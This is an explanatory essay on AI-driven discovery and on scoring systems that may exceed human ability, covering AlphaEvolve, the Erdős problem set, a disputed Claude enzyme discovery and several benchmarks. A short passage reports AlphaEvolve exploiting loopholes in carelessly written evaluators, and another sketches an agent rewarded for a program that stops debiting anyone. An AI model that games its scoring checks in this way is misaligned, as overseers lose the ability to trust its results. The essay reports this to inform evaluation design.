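AlphaEvolve, which Alexander Novikov and colleagues at Google DeepMind described in 2025, applies a similar loop to computer programs. The user supplies a starting program, marks the parts that may change, and writes an evaluator that scores any version. The software picks an earlier program from a database, along with a few others for inspiration, and puts them in a prompt for language models, which propose edits. It then runs and scores the edited program, and saves promising versions for later rounds. It keeps some variety among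 them, because a version that scores poorly now may lead to a better program than the current leader does.

AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a way to multiply two 4 by 4 tables of complex numbers using 48 multiplications. The school method takes 64, and a method that Volker Strassen published in 1969 takes 49 when applied twice. On more than 50 open mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known result in about 75% of cases and beat it in about 20%. Results got worse when the researchers made the models keep editing the original program instead of building on earlier versions, which is direct evidence that remembering earlier attempts matters.

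AlphaEvolve works only on problems whose answers can be scored by a program, called an evaluator, which people have to write well. Bogdan Georgiev, Javier Gómez-Serrano, Terence Tao and Adam Zsolt Wagner used AlphaEvolve on 67 problems later in 2025 and found that it would exploit loopholes in a carelessly written evaluator. At the bank, an evaluator that rewarded the agent for eliminating double debits from the test records might give a high score to a program that stopped debiting anyone.

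### Repeated tries and false passes

Both systems make a great many tries. If each try succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n tries is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If a system has a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing an idea on each independent try, its chance of producing it at least once is 1 − 0.999^1,000 ≈ 63% after 1,000 tries and about 95% after 3,000. An idea that a system almost never has can therefore become likely with enough attempts.

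Finding the right answer among the thousand is a separate problem. A verifier that wrongly passes 1% of bad answers will let through about 10 of them, along with one good answer on average. Someone who picks an accepted answer at random will be right about 9% of the time. Ten times as many tries would produce about 10 good answers and 100 bad ones, so a random pick would be no more likely to be right. To average one bad answer in every ten searches of a thousand tries, the verifier would have to pass only one bad answer in 10,000. If the verifier also rejects half of the good answers, the 63% chance of finding one falls to 39%.

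The true rate may also be higher than 1%. A tester would usually measure this rate on ordinary wrong answers, but a system like AlphaEvolve keeps whatever scores well and builds on it, so it moves towards the mistakes its evaluator misses.

Tries are rarely independent. Suppose a model has a 1% chance per try on a tenth of problems and no chance on the others. It averages one success per 1,000 tries, but a thousand tries on every problem would solve only about 10% of them, rather than the 63% expected if every problem had the same chance of success.

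### The Erdős set

Mathematics has many unsolved problems, which makes it a good place to test search. The mathematician Paul Erdős posed hundreds, and *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, presents 68 of them as a test. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, picked these as some of the most interesting and difficult of the 652 still open in August 2026. Epoch AI gave each of five models one attempt per problem and stopped the attempt after $300 of computing or 72 hours. A solution counted only if the model proved or disproved the statement in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs.

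GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68, and the other four models solved none. In further attempts with larger budgets and different agent set-ups, Astra brought its total to five:

| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

The last column leaves out failed attempts, which makes the solutions look cheap. The attempts cost over $220,000 in total, or about $44,000 per problem solved. The original run cost roughly $20,000, or about $10,000 per problem solved. Every solution to the last three problems cost more than $300, so the official score depends on where Epoch AI set the cost limit.

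The successes were also concentrated in a few problems. Astra succeeded in 14 of these 20 attempts but in none of the 172 attempts at other problems. If every attempt had been equally likely to succeed, the 14 successes would have covered about 13 problems instead of five. This comparison is rough because Epoch AI varied the budgets and the number of attempts, but it suggests that Astra could solve some problems fairly reliably and that a few more attempts at the rest would have achieved little.

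The score may underestimate Astra's ability to find ideas, because a model can find a correct argument but reach its spending limit before it finishes writing the argument in Lean. No human took the test under the same limits. Mathematicians had worked on most of the problems for decades, so even two solutions show that Astra found something they had missed, though they may have been capable of finding it.

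According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), 17 of the 68 had been solved by 29 October 2026, many of them by OpenAI in a single release of over 700 proofs. That is much better than five, but nobody can calculate a success rate without knowing how many attempts it took. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, the paper on the test, Adamczewski and Bloom call such announcements "a numerator without a denominator". By contrast, they report that an earlier project ran an agent on all 353 Erdős statements then in one Lean collection and settled nine, or 2.5%.

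Some solutions may share an idea. Seven of the 68 problems concern Sidon sets, which are sets of numbers in which no two pairs have the same sum. Adamczewski and Bloom think one insight could solve all seven, though they consider this unlikely. A system that found such an insight would gain 10 percentage points but deserve credit for one excellent idea.

Epoch AI's agent could consult 476,000 mathematics papers, but access to those papers made no difference to an agent's accuracy on a related set of conjectures about number sequences. Although Swanson's work suggests that wide reading should help, access to papers isn't enough if the agent doesn't know which two to combine.

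Searches like these will probably get much cheaper. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a given AI workload will fall at least fourfold a year if recent trends continue. At that rate, $220,000 of attempts would cost about $860 after four years. The same budget would then buy more attempts, but they wouldn't help with problems the model has no chance of solving.

### Tests of divergent thinking

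Psychologists have tests that cost much less to run. In the alternative uses test, which J. P. Guilford developed in the mid-twentieth century, people list unusual uses for an object such as a brick. Scorers count the uses and the categories they fall into, and rate how original the uses are. In a newer test, people name ten nouns that are as different from each other as possible, and software uses patterns of word use in text to calculate the average distance between them.

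Machines do well on both tests. Mika Koivisto and Simone Grassini (2023) gave the alternative uses test to 256 people and three chatbots. On average the chatbots' answers were more original, but the best human answers matched or exceeded theirs. Antoine Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues (2026) compared several models with 100,000 people on the word test. GPT-4 scored above the human average, but the more creative half of the people averaged higher than any of the models. Newer models may do better.

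A high score on either test is weak evidence that a person or machine will discover anything. Kyung Hee Kim combined earlier studies in 2008 and found an average correlation of about 0.22 between people's divergent-thinking scores and their creative achievements, which means the scores account for about 5% of the differences in achievement. The link could be weaker still for machines, because a short program that picks random nouns from a dictionary would score well on the word test.

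Research ideas make a more relevant test. Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto (2024) asked experts in language processing to rate research proposals without knowing who had written them. Proposals generated with Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 5.64 out of 10 for novelty, compared with 4.84 for those by human experts. In 2025 the same researchers had 43 experts each spend over 100 hours carrying out one of the proposals. Ratings of the AI ideas then fell much more than ratings of the human ideas, and the AI's lead disappeared, which suggests that an idea can look original because its flaws have not yet been found.

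The 2024 study also found that the model repeated itself. Of 4,000 ideas on a topic, only about 200 were distinct. A statistical method from ecology can estimate how many more a system would produce if it continued. If f₁ ideas have come up exactly once and f₂ exactly twice, a rough minimum for the number still unseen is

f₁² / (2f₂)

Suppose the agent suggests 100 causes for the double debit, and a programmer sorts them into 30 distinct ones, of which 12 came up once and 8 came up twice. Further sampling would probably produce at least 12²/(2 × 8) = 9 more distinct causes. If almost every cause has come up many times, the agent has few new ones left to suggest, and the bank should change the prompt or the model before paying for another thousand suggestions.

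### Checking whether an idea is new

In October 2025 OpenAI's Kevin Weil claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved Erdős problems (SiliconANGLE, 2026). The model had in fact searched the literature and found published solutions that Bloom's website didn't list, which was still useful.

Boden distinguishes ideas that are new to the mind that has them from ideas that are new in history. A student who proves a known theorem without having seen a proof is creative only in the first sense. A machine that repeats an unpublished result from its training data might appear creative in the second sense, even though the result was not new to it.

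A dispute in September 2026 raised both questions. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) announced that Claude, with only general direction from scientists, had found an unknown system in viruses that infect bacteria. The system consists of a reverse transcriptase (an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA), a neighbouring gene and a long row of repeated DNA. The row resembles part of CRISPR, the bacterial system behind a common method of gene editing. *Claude AI discovers CRISPR-like gene-editing system* (Goel, 2026) reports that about 950 agents searched more than 200,000 enzymes in 21 hours, narrowed them to 3,500 candidates and then to 20, and used about 210 million tokens.

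Days later Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that his group had been studying the same system for four years. The group hadn't published the work but had shared drafts and findings with Claude. Anthropic replied that it doesn't train Claude on users' conversations and that its biologists have no access to them. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), a reprinted New York Times article, reports that Mestre's records seem to show he used Claude extensively in his research. Mestre accepts that the match could be a coincidence.

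**New to the world.** Part of the system was already public. Diario TI's *Anthropic usa agentes de Claude para hallar un patrón biológico inédito* points to a 2021 paper that had described such an enzyme, with an unexplained stretch of DNA beside it, in one of these viruses. A 2023 patent filing by a company that Mestre had advised also included the enzymes he had found. Anthropic's claim is therefore that it recognised the repeats and linked them to the enzyme and the neighbouring gene. Mestre says his group had done this more than a year earlier, and another biologist, Seth Shipman, told the newspaper that many people in the field knew about these systems. One of Claude's agents had searched the literature, but a literature search can't find what specialists know and haven't published, so the best check is to ask several of them before making an announcement.

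In *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues base their case that the agents made the discovery independently on records of the agents' sessions. The records show that Claude examined the DNA directly and noticed the unusual repeats, and the researchers trace this to signals inside the model that respond to repeated DNA. This is good evidence of how Claude recognised the pattern, but weaker evidence of why an agent found the system interesting, since earlier exposure could have influenced that without appearing in the records.

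Anthropic could repeat the search with a model whose training ended before Mestre's group found the repeats. If that model also picked out the system, his drafts couldn't have been the source. If it didn't, the result would be ambiguous, because older models are weaker. A second test would be to plant invented oddities in a DNA database and count how many the agents notice. This would show whether they can make such discoveries unaided, though not whether they did so here. NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* notes that nobody has established that Anthropic used Mestre's work.

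A new discovery also isn't necessarily important, and nobody yet knows what this CRISPR-like system does. Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* quotes Aaron Engelhart, a geneticist at the University of Minnesota, who calls the results very interesting but preliminary and says they don't demonstrate gene editing.

### What to report about a search

A claim about search needs five pieces of information. Here they are for Astra's official run and the enzyme search:

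| To report | Astra on the Erdős set | Claude's enzyme search |
|---|---|---|
| Budget | $300 and 72 hours per problem | 21 hours and 210 million tokens |
| Attempts | One per problem, 68 in all | About 950 agent sessions |
| Distinct ideas | Two problems solved | 20 leading candidates, one of them announced as a discovery |
| Verifier | A program that checks proofs | Laboratory tests showing that the repeats produce RNA; function unknown |
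| Human help | None during an attempt | A general instruction, five example enzymes and all the laboratory work |

The enzyme search is harder to assess. The Irish Times reports that Anthropic's scientists didn't describe their exact prompts, and it would also help to know how many of the other 19 candidates were new, already known or mistaken. Anthropic gave more detail about another project, in which Claude designed proteins that attach to chosen targets. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* reports a limit of 48 hours and 12,500 hours of processor time for one set of runs, and says Claude had to check that its designs were original. Two outside firms made and tested the proteins, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders*.

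For the double debit, a useful report from the vendor might state that the agent made 140 suggestions in six hours, covering 22 distinct causes, and that replaying recorded payments confirmed one of those causes. It should also mention that on the second day a programmer told the agent to stop looking for a single faulty component. Without that detail, the bank would credit the agent with the programmer's change to the space of ideas.

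## Scoring tasks that people cannot solve or check

The bank can confirm a suggested cause of the double debit by replaying recorded payments, even if none of its programmers would have thought of that cause. Most advanced work has no comparable test. If an agent hands in a 50-page proof or a new theory of a disease, someone has to be able to tell whether it is right.

Tests written by people can stop working in two ways. They may saturate, with the best systems all scoring close to full marks, or people may become unable to write suitable questions and mark the answers. A harder test fixes the first problem, but only while people can still write one. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (Marro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) calls the second the *post-comprehension regime*, in which people can't reliably tell a hard question from an ambiguous one or check the reference answer that a model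 proposes.

### FrontierMath Tier 4

Tier 4 is the hardest part of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of mathematics problems. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026), from the Chinese news site QbitAI, reports a best score of about 5% on the tier's original 50 problems in July 2025. GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 31.3% by December, according to Marro and colleagues. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% and then solved the only remaining problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated.

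These scores come from more than one version of the problem set. In June 2026 Epoch AI addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems and published a corrected version with 43 Tier 4 problems. Wrong reference answers lower the highest possible score, so if a tenth of them were wrong, a perfect mathematician would get 90%. Some of the rise may therefore come from the corrections, though the tier is saturated either way. The errors also show how hard it had become for specialists to write such problems reliably.

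Forty-three problems are too few for a perfect score to measure a system's ability precisely. A system that solves 95% of problems of this kind would get all 43 right about 11% of the time, and one that solves 99% would do so about 65% of the time. A perfect score shows that one system can do what many specialists could do between them, but not that it exceeds what people can do, because the people who wrote the problems knew how to solve them.

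### Problems of adjustable difficulty

A test built on invented payment logs need never saturate, because a tester can make the logs as long as necessary. But the versions meant to be harder may only be longer, and the River Crossing puzzles showed that the number of steps can be a poor measure of difficulty. Testers would benefit from a measure that doesn't depend on length alone or on how many people or models have solved a problem.

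In algorithmic information theory, the *Kolmogorov complexity* K(x) of a piece of data x is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that prints x and stops. A million zeros have low complexity because a very short program can print them, while a list of a million coin tosses has high complexity because almost certainly no program much shorter than the list can print it.

### The Legg-Hutter measure

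In 2007 Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter used this idea to define a score for general intelligence:

Υ(π) = Σ_μ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, μ is an environment that gives rewards, and V is the total reward the agent can expect there, on a scale from 0 to 1. The sum runs over every environment that a computer could simulate. Simpler environments get more weight. One with a complexity of 10 bits has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with 20 bits has about one in a million.

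The formula doesn't use human performance, so the scale doesn't end at the human level. Genewein and colleagues use the scale to informally ground their idea of a continuum from AGI to superintelligence. AIXI gets the highest possible score. It is a theoretical agent that considers every computable explanation of what it has observed, gives simpler ones more weight and plans accordingly. Other agents can beat AIXI in particular environments, but none has a higher weighted average.

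Nobody can calculate the score exactly. Proving that a program is the shortest one that prints x requires ruling out every shorter program. Some of those may still be running, and no general procedure can tell whether they will ever stop. Researchers can therefore find upper limits for K but can't, in general, confirm its value. The sum also has infinitely many terms.

The score depends, too, on the *reference machine*, the computer or programming language in which the programs are written. For two such machines, A and B,

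K_A(x) ≤ K_B(x) + c

where c is the length of a program that makes A imitate B. Because c is the same for every x, it hardly matters for very complex data. But each bit halves an environment's weight, so a difference of 100 bits can change the weight by a factor of about 10³⁰. Someone could choose a language in which chess is a single short instruction, and chess would then dominate the test. Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter proved in 2015 that for any computable agent, some reference machine gives it almost the highest possible score. Genewein and colleagues accept that the choice may matter in practice.

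### A language model as the reference machine

Hernández-Orallo (2026), in *Artificiality's First Exam*, turns these ideas into a test that people can run, called C-test ONE. It uses a variant of Kolmogorov complexity by Leonid Levin that also counts running time:

Kt(x) = min over programs p of [length(p) + log₂ time(p)]

Kt can be computed in principle, because a program that runs for too long can't give the minimum. It also indicates how long it would take to find the program by search. A search that tries all programs, giving shorter ones more time, finds the right one within about 2^length × time steps, or 2^Kt. For a 20-bit program that runs for 1,024 steps, Kt is 30 bits and the search takes up to about a billion steps, a limit that doubles with each additional bit of Kt.

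C-test ONE uses a small open language model, Qwen3-14B, as the reference machine, and its programs are descriptions in English. The length of a description is the sum of −log₂ P over its tokens, where P is the probability the model assigns to each token given the puzzle. Predictable words therefore add little to the length. The running time is the number of tokens in the model's run.

The puzzles are sequences such as H, H, L, B, B, C, the first letters of the chemical elements. To make one, the software goes through these steps:

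1. A language model, Gemini 3.6 Flash, invents a rule and runs it several times. The software drops the rule if the results disagree.
2. The same model looks for rival rules that fit the visible terms, cost about the same and continue differently. After a, b, b, c, c, for instance, the rule "the nth letter n times" gives another c, while "one a, then each letter twice" gives d. The software shows more terms until no such rival remains.
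3. Qwen3-14B has to continue the sequence correctly with the help of a hint. The cheapest hint that works, plus the logarithm of the running time, sets the difficulty.

The system under test must give the next five terms without a hint. A weak examiner can test a much stronger system this way because the examiner starts from the rule, while the system has to discover it.

Of 151 puzzles, 51 passed every check with Qwen3-14B. Across twelve models, difficulty and success had a rank correlation of −0.79, so harder puzzles did defeat more models. The cost of the hint alone gave −0.78, which means that running time added almost nothing. According to a curve fitted to the results, the success rate of GPT-5.6 Sol drops below one in three at 190 bits, and the hardest puzzle was at 380. There were few puzzles in that range. The choice of reference machine still matters:

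| Reference machine | Puzzles that passed | GPT-5.6 Sol falls below 1/3 at | Hardest puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 32 | 283 bits (extrapolated) | 190 bits |
| Qwen3-14B | 51 | 190 bits | 380 bits |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 38 | 178 bits | 187 bits |

A figure in bits therefore means little without the name of the machine. It is also only an upper limit, since Gemini may have missed a hint that takes fewer bits. Hernández-Orallo acknowledges that the puzzles are in English and draw mainly on Western culture. The study reports no human scores, so it doesn't show whether 190 bits is above or below what people can manage. People could take the test, though, since sequence puzzles have been part of IQ tests for decades.

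### Answers that are easy to check

Some answers are hard to find but easy to check. A tester can multiply two large prime numbers and ask for the factors of the result, using larger primes to make the problem harder. In 2020 a team used many machines to factor a 250-digit number called RSA-250, which took the equivalent of about 2,700 years of computing on a single processor core. Anyone with a computer can check the answer by multiplying the two factors, and neither the tester nor the marker needs to be able to solve the problem.

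Few important questions have answers that are as easy to check as a factorisation. If a replayed payment debits a customer twice, the program has a fault, but even a million replays without a double debit don't prove that it has none. A check may also cover only part of what people want, as when AlphaEvolve exploited loopholes in carelessly written evaluators. And success at factoring may come from a specialised method and a lot of computing rather than from any wider ability.

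### Formal proofs and the 722 manuscripts

A proof checker such as Lean can confirm a general claim, including a claim that something never happens. Its kernel, a small program, checks that every step of the formal proof follows from the axioms and earlier results, regardless of the proof's length or author.

To accept a proof too long to read, people have to trust the kernel that checks it. They don't have to trust the AI system that wrote it, so Marro and colleagues are mistaken about the proof itself when they argue that formal proof only moves the problem. Their stronger objection is that the statement proved may not be what anyone meant. Suppose the vendor proves that the bank's program never debits the same payment number twice. If a retry gets a new payment number, the customer still pays twice even though the theorem is true. Someone therefore has to read the statement and every definition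 it uses, which is usually much less work than reading the proof but takes just as much expertise.

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by a model it hadn't released, many of them with Lean proofs. A Lean proof that uses no extra assumptions shows that the formal theorem follows from the axioms. It doesn't show that the English text describes that theorem correctly, or that the result is new or important. For example, The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* reports that the release includes a proof of the Hodge conjecture for CM abelian varieties. That is a special case, so even a flawless proof would leave the general conjecture open.

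OpenAI says that the manuscripts without formal proofs could contain errors, so they remain claims until mathematicians have checked them. Some of the manuscripts with formal proofs have also had an outside check. Many of the solved problems in Epoch AI's Erdős set come from this release, and Epoch AI had supplied formal statements for that set in advance, which is good protection against proving the wrong thing. At 20 hours per manuscript, reviewing all 722 would take one mathematician more than seven years of full-time work.

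### Contests between models

Most work can't be formalised, but someone may still be able to point to mistakes in it. A person who can't check a whole proof may easily see that a particular number is a counterexample to one of its claims. Marro and colleagues use this difference to score answers in a contest between models. They count an answer as correct if no rival model can make a convincing case that it contains an error.

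In the contest, one model writes a question and answers it. Every other model may attack that answer or argue that the question is ambiguous, and the question is thrown out if any attack succeeds. A second model then answers the surviving question, and the author either accepts the answer or points to a specific error. If the two disagree, they can debate for up to five turns each. The remaining models act as judges, and a dispute goes to people if the judges aren't unanimous.

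The results give each model a strength as an answerer (β) and as a question-setter (α), and each question an additional difficulty (δ):

P(answerer wins) = 1 / (1 + e^−(β − α − δ))

If β is 2 higher than α + δ, the answerer should win 88% of the time. Nobody has to rate the questions' difficulty beforehand.

Eight models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 Speciale, each wrote questions on 44 areas of mathematics. The ranking of the models used 1,897 question-and-answer pairs, of which the answerer won 1,226. Its rank correlation with scores on three human-written competitions was 0.82 to 0.85. However, four of the models scored above 80% on all three competitions and the other four scored below 30%, so a ranking that separated these two groups and ordered the models within each at random would average a correlation of about 0.76.

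Marro and colleagues also replaced the human judges with models and got almost the same ranking, even with GPT-3.5 as the judge. They take this to suggest that people could judge systems much stronger than themselves. This is weak evidence, because people had decided only 44 of the disputes over answers, too few to change the ranking much. A comparison that used the stronger GPT-5.4 as a stand-in for the truth gives better evidence. By that standard, GPT-3.5 got only 16% of its own answers right, but 95% of its verdicts on other models' answers were correct.

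The method misses errors that every model shares, because it relies on models to find each other's errors. To look for surviving wrong answers, the researchers compared pairs of surviving answers to the same question and found that 4.2% contradicted each other. Among the four strongest models the figure was at most 0.4%, but this check also misses mistakes that both models make. The published sample questions are at the level of university courses, so the method hasn't yet been tested on mathematics that no person understands. The contest also ranks models only against each other, so the researchers would have to include people as answerers to find out whether any model exceeds human ability.

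### Predictions checked against later events

Answers can sometimes be scored against physical measurements. In CASP, a contest held every two years since 1994, teams predict the structures of proteins that laboratories have measured or are about to measure but haven't published. The organisers score the predictions by comparing them with the measurements, so they don't need to know how to work out a structure from the protein's sequence. DeepMind's AlphaFold won in 2020 with a median score of about 92 out of 100.

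Testers can score forecasts of events in a similar way. The system gives a probability p before the event, and the tester later calculates the squared error (p − o)², where o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. For a forecast of 80%, the squared error is 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. The bank could ask the agent and its programmers to forecast which combinations of settings will produce double debits in next month's load tests, and seal both sets of forecasts before the tests begin.

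Comparing an AI agent's predictions with those of human programmers takes time and many predictions, because luck plays a large part in each one. If the agent is right 70% of the time and the programmers 60%, a tester needs about 350 independent predictions from each side to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Using past events would be quicker, but the outcomes may be in the agent's training data. Accurate predictions also don't show that the agent's explanation is correct, since a wrong theory can produce good predictions for a while.

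### The case against human yardsticks

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, object to measuring AI against people at all. They argue that evolution made people good at a narrow range of tasks, and that people overestimate how general their abilities are because they can't see their own limits. Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player ever, is good at chess only by human standards, since ordinary computers now play far better. A test built around human performance may therefore leave out valuable tasks that people can't do. It may also favour imitation, although systems can surpass people by learning through self-play instead.

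Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk have replied that brains are general because they can learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data, which is close to Deutsch's position. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that people have limited time, memory and attention, and can handle only a tiny share of possible problems. That answer is convincing if the goal is to measure what people can do in practice.

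They would instead measure how fast a system learns new tasks. But they don't specify whether to measure speed in hours, examples or computing power, or which tasks are useful enough to include, and they report no test of the measure. They reject OpenAI's definition of AGI because testing it would need an ever-growing set of tasks, but testing learning speed also needs a supply of new tasks.

More importantly, their own definition requires a system to adapt "to exceed humans at any task humans can do", and nobody can establish that without measuring humans. The objection is a good reason not to let human ability decide which tasks go into a test or where its scale ends, but it isn't a reason to leave people out. A tester can measure working memory by the number of interacting conditions, or a dependency chain by the number of steps, and score people and machines on the same scale. If no person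 can do a task, the human score is zero, which is also worth reporting.

### What ASI-Bench measures

The name ASI-Bench suggests a test for superintelligence. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *ASI-Bench*, describe 60 research projects in 11 fields, including physics, biology and robotics. Each project comes in four versions with the same data, required outputs and scoring. In one project, for example, the agent has to predict how a physical system changes over time. The versions differ in how much help they give, and these are the average scores of 18 combinations of model and harness:

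| Version | What the agent receives | Average score (of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| B1 | The full method, step by step | 50.9 |
| B2 | The method, without the procedure | 29.1 |
| B3 | Only the goal and the data | 26.6 |
| B4 | The same as B3, plus irrelevant information | 27.0 |

Removing the detailed procedure lowers scores by almost 22 points, while then removing the method lowers them by only 2.5 more. Zhou and colleagues conclude that systems have less trouble choosing a method than turning it into a working procedure. The best system, GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest setting, scored slightly higher on B3 (51.6) than on B2 (49.6), though the difference is within the variation between runs. Comparing scores with and without this guidance is the most useful part of the test, because it shows how much of a result depends on human instructions. The vendor could likewise report its agent's results with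 and without a programmer's plan for the search.

ASI-Bench doesn't measure superintelligence, because it scores an agent's results against reference results that the researchers could already produce and check. An agent with full marks would only have caught up with them, and it might even lose marks for a better result that differs from the reference. Zhou and colleagues don't report how human researchers score on the same tasks, so we can't tell whether the best system, which scored 51.6, is above or below the human level. Genewein and colleagues' standard for superintelligence amounts to outdoing at least 100,000 years of expert work, whereas ASI-Bench took its makers about 31,000 hours, or roughly 16 working years.

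We could learn more about human limits from the test if specialists did the B3 versions with the same data and several time limits. To leave room for scores above the human level, the test would also need projects whose results nobody knows yet but an experiment will soon reveal, as in CASP.
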